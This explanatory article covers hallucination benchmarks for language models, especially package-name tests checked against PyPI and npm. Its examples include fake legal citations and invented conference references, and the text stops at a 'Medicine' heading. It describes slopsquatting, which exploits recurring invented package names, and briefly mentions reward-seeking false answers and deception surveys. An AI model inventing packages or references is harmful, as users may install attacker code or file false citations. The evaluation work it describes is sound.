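# Hallucination tests for language models and the place of package-name tests among them

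## What a hallucination test measures

A hallucination test measures how often a language model produces statements that are false, invented or unsupported by the source they should be based on. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. Many hallucination tests ask a model general-knowledge questions or have it summarise a document, then check the response. A narrower kind asks for computer code and checks whether the packages it relies on exist. Packages are ready-made components that programmers download by name.

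### Why fluent text can be false

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that none of this text is labelled true or false, so the model receives only examples of fluent language. Spelling and closing brackets follow rules that recur throughout the text, so these errors disappear as models grow. But no rule predicts a person's date of birth. Unless the training text repeats the date often enough, the model can reproduce only the form of an answer, and a sentence with the wrong date reads just like one with the right date.

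Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this observation into a theorem. They imagine a sorting task in which valid statements from the training text are half of the pile and random errors the other half. The model sorts by its own probabilities: it accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which the same model generates errors then has a lower limit:

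error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − miscalibration

Both subtracted terms are usually small. The first is small for birthdays because each has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The second, miscalibration, is here the gap between the probability that the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and their probability in the training text, and pretraining tends to shrink it. For arbitrary facts, it follows that the model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

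The theorem does not account for every case. Titles of books and articles also recur, on publishers' pages and in reference lists, but models have still invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Later stages of training are supposed to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that they survive partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations. Human raters, whose preferences steer much of the later training, tend to favour responses that agree with them, and Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs.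 OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. This may conflict with the proof less than it seems to, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model and the truth as a hallucination, and "I don't know" is presumably a mismatch too.

### Hallucination, factuality, faithfulness and abstention

Asked what the letters PGGB stand for, DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", one of three wrong expansions that Kalai and colleagues collected from three chatbots. That is a hallucination: output that reads as plausible but is false, invented or unsupported by the source it should rest on. (Usage varies; Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measure hallucination against the model's training data and input instead of against the world.)

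Factuality means that a statement agrees with the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example answer "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah", which is not factual because the capital is Riyadh.

A statement is faithful if it agrees with a document or instruction supplied in the prompt, whether or not it is true. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui et al., 2024) describes a source document that misprints the title of the album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" contains an error if the tester is measuring factuality, but not if the tester is measuring faithfulness. The reverse is true of a summary that silently corrects the title.

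Abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know instead of answering, for example "I don't know when she was born." *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, describes a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where the model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess anyway. A tester has to decide beforehand whether to count such a response as an abstention. Abstentions matter to any hallucination rate because a model can easily lower its rate by abstaining more often. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, give the extreme case of a model that only ever outputs "I don't know", which never hallucinates but is useless.

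### The five parts of a test

Every hallucination test has prompts, a unit to judge, a reference, a human or automated judge, and a score. For example, suppose a tester asks a model when the public library in the imaginary town of Ostermoor opened and who designed it. The model answers that the library opened in 1911 and that the architect was Clara Voss, who also designed the town hall. A published history of the town confirms the library's opening year and architect but credits the town hall to somebody else.

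The prompts are the questions or tasks that the tester gives the model. The library question would be one of many. SimpleQA, a widely used set, has 4,326 short factual questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The choice of prompts determines which errors can appear. Questions about small-town libraries will probably turn up many more errors than questions about national capitals. Once a fixed set is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of the next model, so Bang and colleagues generate new questions each time they run their test.

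The unit is the piece of output that the tester judges. If the unit is the whole answer, the Ostermoor response is wrong because it contains a false statement, though a more lenient tester might pass it because nobody asked about the town hall. If the unit is the single claim, the response contains two true claims and one false one. If the unit is the single name, the tester checks only whether an architect called Clara Voss existed, and the response passes. All three verdicts are correct for the same two sentences, so hallucination rates from tests with different units are not comparable.

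The reference is whatever the judge checks the output against, which here is the town history. In other tests it may be an answer key, a set of search results, a document supplied in the prompt or a register of names. If the tester had pasted in a tourist leaflet that gives the year as 1912 and asked the model to answer from it, "1911" would be a faithfulness error even though it is true. References also have gaps. If the town history never mentioned the town hall, the third claim would be unsupported, and the tester would need a rule for whether to count unsupported claims as false.

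The judge decides whether the output agrees with the reference. A person can do this, but slowly. A program can search the response for "1911", which works for dates but badly for anything that people phrase in several ways. Many testers therefore use a second language model as the judge and give it written instructions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no answer. Its instructions tell the judging model to count a response as an abstention if it expresses ignorance or high uncertainty, or says that the question itself is faulty, but not if it answers the question as written without sufficient caveats. The judging model also makes mistakes, and these affect the result along with those of the model under test.

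The tester turns the verdicts into a score, which depends on what the tester divides by. Suppose the set has 100 questions like the one about the library, and the model answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 15. The wrong answers make up 25% of all questions and 29% of the questions it attempted. A report could call either figure "the hallucination rate".

### Packages, registries and the two kinds of name

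For common jobs such as resizing a picture or reading a settings file, programmers usually use a package, a unit of reusable code that they install by name from a public index called a registry. The programming language Python has the registry PyPI, and JavaScript, the language most web pages use, has npm. Together they hold millions of packages.

An install command fetches a package from a registry by name. When a programmer types `pip install numpy`, pip looks up numpy in PyPI and installs the files it finds under that name, along with any other packages numpy needs. The command `npm install` does the same for JavaScript. The command fails if the registry has no entry under the name, and otherwise fetches whatever the entry's owner has put there. PyPI and npm accept uploads from anonymous users without rigorous checks, so an attacker can register a name that language models tend to invent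 and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

Installing a package puts its code on the computer, but a program still has to load it, which in Python takes a line such as `import numpy`. The name in the import line usually matches the name in the install command. This is only a convention, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* makes clear, and PyPI does not enforce it. The best-known exception is Pillow, an image library that programmers install with `pip install Pillow` but load with `import PIL`. Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library called PIL, and its developers kept the old import name so that existing users could switch easily.

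Install names and import names also don't correspond one to one. An install name is unique within a registry, but several packages may supply the same import name, and one package may supply more than one. For example, the package attrs provides both `attrs` and an older `attr`. Some import names have no install name, because Python comes with a standard library of modules, such as `json` and `math`, that a program can import without a separate installation.

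A tester who looks up names from import lines in PyPI may therefore report a real library as an invention, or pass a name that belongs to an unrelated package. The first three versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of package names in the output of recent models, made this mistake by counting the import names of real packages as package names. The standard library also needs separate handling, and *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports its rates with and without a correction for it.

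### A package request in the same five parts

In one request from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in code, a user with a deadline needs the npm package dotenv-vault-lite to load environment variables from a file. (Environment variables are settings, often passwords, that a program reads from outside its own code.) The npm registry has no package of that name, but DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip.

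This prompt is induced, meaning that it supplies a false package name and tests whether the model accepts it. A natural prompt would ask for code that loads environment variables and let the model choose the package, so any invented name would come from the model.

The unit in a package-name test is the single package name. To collect the names, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, searched responses for install commands, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked it to recommend packages for the original question.

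Spracklen and colleagues used the master list of all packages in the relevant registry as their reference. The choice of registry matters because a name that is valid in PyPI may not exist in npm. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts such misplaced names as package hallucinations, along with names that exist in no registry. It also classes package hallucination as a form of factuality error. In the dotenv-vault-lite example, the response followed the user's request and used the package the user named, but it wrongly treated that package as real.

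Once the tester has a clean list of install names, the judge can be a few lines of code that look up each name and return present or absent. This involves none of the interpretation that judging the Ostermoor answer required.

The score can be a mention-level rate, which divides hallucinated package references by all package references, or a generation-level rate, which divides responses that contain at least one hallucinated package by all responses. If the DeepSeek response had referred once to dotenv-vault-lite and once to express, a real npm package, its mention-level rate would be 50% and its generation-level rate 100%. A response that only warned the user that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist would count as free of hallucinations in the generation-level rate and would be left out of the mention-level rate.

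So a package-name test is a hallucination test whose reference is a list of names. It performs an existence check, which establishes only whether a named thing exists. The configuration options that DeepSeek-V3.2 made up do not affect the score, and a response would pass if it recommended a real package for the wrong job or described functions that the package lacks. The list also changes from day to day, so the date of the check matters. A package hallucination is a reference to a package that was not in the registry when the model named it, but if someone registers dotenv-vault-lite tomorrow, the same response will pass a check against tomorrow's list, whatever the new package contains.

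## How hallucination benchmarks are sorted

A benchmark is a published test that different teams can run in the same way to compare their results. Researchers have published dozens of hallucination benchmarks, and the scores from two of them may be largely unrelated. One may check statements against facts about the world and another against a supplied document. Some test the programs that look for hallucinations in language models' output, rather than the models themselves.

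### Tests of models and tests of detectors

To measure how often a model hallucinates, a tester sends it prompts and judges the responses. A detector is a program that flags hallucinations in text a model has already written. Testing a detector requires a fixed collection of outputs, each labeled as hallucinated or not. The tester runs the detector on the collection and compares its results with the labels. A common score, F1, combines the share of flagged outputs that were hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the detector flagged.

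The proportion of hallucinations in such a collection reflects how the collection was built, not how often any model hallucinates. In HaluEval, a well-known collection, half of the answers in the question-answering part are hallucinations because its makers prompted a model to produce them. The figure is 35% in TRIVIA+, which Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They picked questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the correct one, so that their annotators would have more hallucinations to label.

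Benchmark names add to the confusion. HaluEval tests detectors, but HaluEval 2.0 is a set of questions that measures models. HHEM is the name of both a detector from the company Vectara and a leaderboard that uses this detector to judge how faithfully models summarise documents. Even specialists mix the two kinds. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of benchmarks for detectors, includes FACTS Grounding and ERBench, which both measure models.

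### Factuality and faithfulness

The most common way to sort benchmarks is by what they check the output against, which separates tests of factuality from tests of faithfulness. In a 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues split factuality errors into fabrications and contradictions of known facts, and faithfulness errors into departures from the instruction, the supplied context and the response's own logic. Later surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep the two main categories.

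Testers can use this division to decide what to collect before the test begins, but it is easy to misapply. For example, an answer key may give "Riyadh" as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and a model may answer "Riyadh, which is also the country's largest city". The addition is true but isn't in the key. The answer will pass if the judge looks for false statements, but fail if the judge flags everything that isn't in the key.

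*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) measured how much this matters. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled a third of them and mostly agreed. Seven language models then judged the same answers under different prompts. One prompt was, in effect, to check whether the reference supported everything in the answer. Another was to fail an answer only if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim.

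The person labelled 51% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of them as hallucinated under the faithfulness prompt and 59% under the factual-correctness prompt. Its agreement with the person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.02 under the first prompt to 0.62 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71, so it presumably let most true additions pass under either prompt. When the researchers cut the extra details out of the answers in a follow-up, the share of correct answers wrongly failed under the faithfulness prompt dropped from 53% to 23%. A benchmark that its makers describe as a factuality test may therefore actually measure how closely answers stick to a very short answer key.

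Zhang and colleagues used three categories in another 2023 survey. Input-conflicting output departs from what the user supplied, context-conflicting output contradicts something the model wrote earlier, and fact-conflicting output contradicts established knowledge. The second category is useful for long conversations and stories, because a tester can find contradictions there without any outside reference. Its name is confusing because most other authors use "context" to mean the supplied document.

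### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

Bang and colleagues object that neither survey takes account of what was in the model's training data. A model can give a false answer because its training data were out of date, or because it made something up, and they want to count only the second as hallucination. Their benchmark, HalluLens, rests on two definitions:

- An extrinsic hallucination is "a generation which is not consistent with the training data" and which the input context can neither support nor refute.
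- An intrinsic hallucination is "a generation which is not consistent with the input context", meaning whatever the user put in the prompt.

They treat factuality as separate from hallucination. Factuality concerns whether output is correct according to an outside authority, regardless of what the model had access to.

They illustrate the difference with the Summer Olympics. In one case, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers in December 2024 that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. This is false but agrees with the training data, so it is a factuality error and not a hallucination. In another case, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. This is true but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. A description of Storyhouse, a nonexistent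 bookstore in Hong Kong, would be an extrinsic hallucination.

These are kept apart because they need different fixes. A model that abstains more often will hallucinate less but won't know anything new. Search results can give an outdated model current information, but they don't by themselves stop it from inventing nonexistent bookstores.

The definitions are hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contain. Bang and colleagues address this by asking about Wikipedia pages, which most models have presumably seen, and about things that don't exist, which no model can have learned about. They also count output as consistent with the training data if any part of the data supports it. By this rule, a model that repeats a popular myth is not hallucinating, even though the myth can mislead a user just as a hallucination can. Bang and colleagues therefore class TruthfulQA,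 whose questions invite common misconceptions, as a factuality benchmark.

Other benchmarks are harder to classify. Bang and colleagues think SimpleQA could serve as a test of extrinsic hallucination, since about 80% of its questions come from Wikipedia and it records when a model doesn't attempt an answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) expresses more doubt, because nobody has established that the training data contain the answers to all the questions. Differences in scores across such benchmarks partly reflect different definitions of hallucination.

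The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues call output intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the supplied context and extrinsic if the context cannot verify it. Their definitions don't refer to training data. If a summary adds something its source never mentions, Chen and colleagues would call the addition extrinsic, but Bang and colleagues would call it intrinsic because the input doesn't support it.

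### One sentence under each definition

Suppose a tester gives a model a leaflet about the Ostermoor library to summarise. The leaflet names Clara Voss as the library's architect and doesn't mention the town hall. The summary includes the sentence "Voss also designed the town hall." This is false, but the model learned it from an old newspaper article in its training data.

The sentence fails a factuality test because somebody else designed the town hall, and a faithfulness test because the leaflet doesn't support it. A tester who uses Huang and colleagues' categories and wants one label per error therefore needs a rule for choosing. In Zhang and colleagues' division, this error is most naturally fact-conflicting, since the leaflet contains nothing about the town hall that the sentence could conflict with. Chen and colleagues would call it extrinsic. Bang and colleagues would call it intrinsic,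 because the input doesn't support it, and not extrinsic, because the training data do.

If the tester supplies no leaflet and asks what Voss designed, the model gives the same sentence for the same reason. The answer is still a factuality error, but it is no longer a hallucination under the HalluLens definitions because there is no document for it to be unfaithful to.

### Granularity, provenance and typology

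Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by how their makers built them. They use three axes, which they call granularity, provenance and typology.

Granularity is the size of the piece of text that gets a label. A response-level benchmark would label the whole Ostermoor summary as hallucinated, and a claim-level benchmark would label one claim in it as unsupported. In a span-level benchmark, annotators mark the offending words, and they may disagree over whether to mark "also designed the town hall" or only "the town hall". Belikova and Rykov measured how such disagreements affect scores, using 154 outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps the marks of several annotators. They treated one annotator's marks as if a detector had produced them and scored them against all the words the others had marked. The same marks scored an average of 0.07 if the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 if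 overlapping characters earned credit, and 0.75 if a mark only had to lie inside one of the others'.

Provenance is how the hallucinations got into the benchmark. Natural hallucinations occur while a model does an ordinary task. Semi-natural ones are a model's real errors under conditions that make errors likely. PsiloQA, for example, withheld the text a model needed to answer the questions. Synthetic benchmarks contain errors produced on purpose, as in HaluEval, or falsified documents, as in FaithEval.

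Whether a benchmark's errors are deliberate or natural can greatly affect a detector's score. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, but the same approach reached only 66–69% on collections of natural hallucinations. When they plotted the texts by similarity, HaluEval's deliberate errors were separate from the correct answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with them. The detector probably scored so well on HaluEval because it had learned to recognise text written to be wrong.

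Benchmarks differ in their typology, or set of labels. Some have only "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". RAGTruth, which covers answers and summaries based on supplied documents, separates conflicts with the document from "baseless" additions, and marks each as evident or subtle. The sentence about the town hall would be a baseless addition. Other benchmarks label the form of the error, such as a wrong name or a wrong relation between two things. Finer labels help when a detector finds contradictions well but misses additions, a difference that two labels would not reveal.

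These axes are mainly useful for checking whether two scores are comparable, and with small changes they also apply to tests of models. In a package-name test, the granularity is a single name and the typology has two labels, present and absent. Natural prompts correspond roughly to natural provenance, and induced prompts to semi-natural provenance, because the tester plants a false name to elicit an error.

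### Sorting by task and by kind of deception

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an undated survey of 81 datasets, sorts them into four tiers, mostly by task:

- fact verification, either general or in a particular field such as medicine
- question answering, divided into open-domain questions, questions that combine several documents, and common-sense reasoning
- multimodal tests, in which a model describes or answers questions about images
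- specialised tests, which cover misread instructions, recognition of uncertainty and staying in character during role-play

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* is useful for finding a dataset but less so for interpreting a score. The survey puts HaluEval in both of its first two tiers and lists HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, under both question answering and uncertainty. It also includes MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. Its diagram of the main datasets has no package-name test, and the closest entry is a dataset of summaries of computer code. The Ostermoor summary would probably go under fact verification, where the survey puts other summarisation datasets, but that category wouldn't identify what was wrong with the sentence about the town hall.

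*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as one form of deception, which it defines by the effect on the reader, regardless of intent. It sorts 50 benchmarks by what the output misrepresents and by whether it does so through fabrication, omission or a misleading presentation of true statements. All 50 test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on misleading presentation. Package-name tests look only for fabrication, so a response that recommends a real package without mentioning that its developers abandoned it years ago would pass.

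(Some surveys sort hallucinations by cause instead. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, distinguish causes in the data, in training and in the generation of the response. This is more useful to a developer than to a tester, who usually sees only the output.)

### The package-name test among other benchmarks

None of these schemes covers everything a tester needs to know before comparing two hallucination rates. The table sorts ten tests by the reference they check output against, the unit they score, the judge they use and how they treat abstention.

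Bang and colleagues wrote three tasks for HalluLens. PreciseWikiQA consists of short questions, LongWiki of requests for longer explanations, and NonExistentRefusal of questions about things that don't exist. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) describes LongFact as a set of prompts for long answers, and SAFE as the procedure that splits those answers into facts and checks each one by web search. ERBench builds its questions from databases. ANAH 2.0 and FaithEval both supply documents for the model to answer from. The documents in ANAH 2.0 are accurate, while those in FaithEval lack the answer, contradict one another or contain false statements.

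| Benchmark | Reference | Unit | Judge | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer key | Whole short answer | Language model | Separate category, "not attempted" |
| TruthfulQA | Lists of true and false answers | Whole answer, or a choice from a list | Language model, or the tested model's own probabilities for each choice | Correct answer to some questions |
| PreciseWikiQA | Answer taken from a Wikipedia page | Whole short answer | Language model | Separate rate, lower is better |
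| LongWiki | Wikipedia passages | Claim | Language model | Separate rate, lower is better |
| LongFact with SAFE | Web search results | Claim | Language model | No separate count, but too few facts lower the score |
| NonExistentRefusal | Databases and web searches that confirm the thing doesn't exist | Whole response | Language model | Correct response |
| ERBench | Database of linked facts | Answer and the reason given for it | Program | Counted as missing, not as hallucination |
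| ANAH 2.0 | Supplied document | Sentence | Model trained to label hallucinations | No separate count |
| FaithEval | Supplied document and answer key | Whole response | Program that searches for the expected answer | Correct response if the document lacks the answer |
| Package-name test | Registry | Package name | Program that looks up the name | A response with no names adds nothing to the mention-level rate and lowers the generation-level rate |

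Like the package-name test, LongWiki and LongFact break a response into small pieces and check each one. HaluEval 2.0 reports the share of statements in each response that are hallucinated and the share of responses with at least one hallucinated statement, which are much like the package-name test's mention-level and generation-level rates. Induced prompts closely resemble NonExistentRefusal, since both present the model with something that doesn't exist and test whether it responds as if it were real. Natural prompts are more like LongWiki, because the items to check come from the model's response rather than the prompt.

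Package-name tests are more unusual in their reference, a registry's master list of packages. Wikipedia and web searches cover only a fraction of what is true, so a claim they don't support may still be correct. The master list covers nearly everything that a programmer can install from that registry by name, so if a name is missing, the tester can conclude that the package wasn't available there at that time. The main exceptions are packages from outside the registry, such as a company's private ones.

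With a near-complete list, a yes-or-no verdict is enough. The judge in PreciseWikiQA chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "unverifiable", and Bang and colleagues had to decide how to count the last of these. (They count it as a hallucination.)

Like FaithEval and ERBench, but unlike most benchmarks in the table, the test also needs no language model as judge. This matters most when hallucination rates are low. In NonExistentRefusal, the judging model agreed with people about 95% of the time. One model, Llama-3.1-405B, accepted only 2.3% of the invented businesses, events and products in the test, which is less than the roughly 5% of cases where the judge disagreed with people. Looking names up in a registry avoids this kind of error, although a program can still make mistakes when it extracts the names from a response.

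A registry records which packages exist, not what was in a model's training data, so the package-name test measures factuality as Bang and colleagues define it. Usually this makes no difference, because a name that a model invents is missing from both. But a model can fail the test while remaining consistent with its training data if it recommends a package that its owner deleted after the data were collected. A model can also pass the test with a name it invented if someone registered that name after the data were collected.

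## What counts as a hallucination in law, medicine, scholarship and code

### Two senses of "confabulation"

Some authors write "confabulation" instead of "hallucination", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In psychiatry, patients confabulate when they fill gaps in their memory with false recollections that they believe.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for roughly everything that other authors call hallucination. The generative AI volume (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false and may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context.

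Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, narrow the term "hallucination" to confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if the answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers a program uses to choose each word. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude misconceptions that a model repeats consistently because its training data contain them, false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors have different causes, and Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group them all under one name.

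Their method for finding confabulations follows from the definition. They put the same question to a model ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other. They then calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

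Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is confabulating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning, on 30 combinations of model and task. They measured how often a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy based only on wording. The grouping sometimes fails. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

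Suppose a programmer wants to search the catalogue of the Ostermoor library, and a model recommends a Python package, `ostermoor-catalog`, that isn't in PyPI. If the model recommends that name on all ten runs, the entropy is 0. The name is then a confabulation in NIST's sense, because it is false and the model stated it confidently, but not in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because it isn't arbitrary. If the model invents a different name on each run, the names are confabulations in both senses.

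Slopsquatting makes this difference important. An attacker gains most from invented names that recur, as many do, and a method that looks for variation will miss exactly those names. (A name might also survive ten identical runs but change when the programmer rewords the request. That arguably makes it arbitrary, but repeating one prompt wouldn't reveal it.)

Another paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describes hallucination by its cause. The model answers without the necessary knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. A model that repeatedly invents the same name also answers without the necessary knowledge, but its answers are not arbitrary or inconsistent.

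### Invented, misdescribed and unsuitable

Lawyers, researchers, doctors and programmers all rely on named things outside the text in front of them, such as cases, papers, drugs and packages. A model can get such a reference wrong in three ways:

- The thing doesn't exist. The reference is invented.
- The thing exists but doesn't say or do what the model claims. The reference is misdescribed.
- The thing exists and the model describes it correctly, but it is wrong for the purpose. The reference is unsuitable.

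Each error requires a different check.

| Domain | To find an invented reference | To find a misdescribed one | To find an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Look up the case in a legal database | Read the court's opinion | Check which courts it binds and whether a later court overruled it |
| Scholarship | Look up the title and authors in an index | Read the paper | Check for a retraction and whether the study fits the question |
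| Medicine | Look up the drug or test in a reference work | Read the prescribing information | Read the patient's record |
| Code | Look up the package in a registry | Read the documentation or run the code | Check that someone still maintains the package and that it does the job |

The checks in the first column are quick, and a program can do most of them. Those in the last column usually need an expert who knows the circumstances, which helps explain why most published counts of false references cover invented ones.

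### Law

The best-known legal case is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a submission that cited and quoted at least six court decisions that don't exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers handed in purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared falsely on an opinion.

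The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such filings. His labels distinguish invented material ("fabricated"), false quotations, and real material that a party misrepresented. One filing can have several labels. For Mata v. Avianca, he records ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

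The database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. It grew by about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

These numbers show that the problem is common and persistent in court filings, but they can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with a language model, and the database can't include inventions that no one noticed. Charlotin generally requires a court to have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some cases where a court addressed an allegation of AI use without confirming it.

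To measure a hallucination rate, a tester has to put questions to the software. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three research tools sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan before they began, and read every answer themselves. They also put the questions to GPT-4, a general-purpose model, for comparison.

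They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a claim. An answer that was right on the law but cited a case that didn't support it therefore counted as a hallucination. They classed refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete.

Each of the legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and hallucinated on at least 17%, so more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations.

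The errors that Magesh and colleagues print as examples are of all three kinds:

- GPT-4 invented a provision of a statute.
- Ask Practical Law AI received a question that wrongly implied that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. It accepted the premise and added more false information about the case, so it misdescribed a real decision.
- Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from Casey, a real decision on abortion. The Supreme Court overruled Casey in 2022, so the case was unsuitable as a statement of current law.

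(The last two come from trial questions and don't count towards the rates.)

A fourth example is harder to classify. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which is a real document. The tool invented a source if each paragraph counts as a source, but misdescribed a real one if only the whole document counts. A check that looks up only the document's name would miss the error.

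The same problem affects advertising for legal tools, which often leaves "hallucination" undefined, as Magesh and colleagues point out. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". On a narrow reading, this could be true of a tool whose links all open real cases, even if half of those cases didn't support the sentences that cited them.

Retrieval probably helps most with invented cases, because it puts real ones in the model's prompt. It helps less with unsuitable cases, because search engines mostly choose documents by the similarity of their text, and an overruled decision, or one from another state, can resemble the question as closely as the right one does. Some legal questions also have no settled answer. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), which presents a general test of hallucination in Arabic, leaves out law altogether because the correct answer so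 often depends on the country.

The rates are also old. Magesh and colleagues tested only three tools, as they were in early 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17–33% as the rate for legal tools that use retrieval, citing the 2025 law journal version, but the figure may not describe the tools on sale now. The UNC page also reports a change to one US state's court rules, under which filings must verify that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule covers invented cases and at least some misdescribed ones, but not obviously a real, accurately cited case that a later court has overruled.

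### Scholarship

An academic reference is invented if no such paper exists, misdescribed if the paper doesn't report the finding the model attributes to it, and unsuitable if, for example, the journal has retracted the paper.

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published an audit of papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The company scanned 4,841 papers that had passed peer review and been accepted in 2025, and reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them.

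About 1% of the papers contained at least one invented reference. If the average paper has 40 references, the audit covered nearly 200,000 of them, and about one in 2,000 (0.05%) was invented. The share of papers corresponds to the generation-level rate in a package-name test, and the share of references corresponds to the mention-level rate.

Neither figure measures how often a model invents references. Nobody knows how many of the researchers used a model for their bibliographies, and careful ones would have deleted any fake references they noticed. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding such errors.

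The audit also shows that it is harder to decide whether a cited paper exists than whether a package does. Some of the references matched no real paper. Others resembled one but had a reworded title, extra authors, or first names apparently guessed from initials. A human author can make some of these mistakes without using a language model. A registry returns a package only under its exact name, but a tester checking references has to decide how many details must be wrong before a citation counts as invented rather than careless. Testers with different thresholds will report different rates for the same bibliography.

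An index lookup also can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Somebody has to read the papers to count these cases, as Magesh and colleagues did with legal sources.

### Medicine

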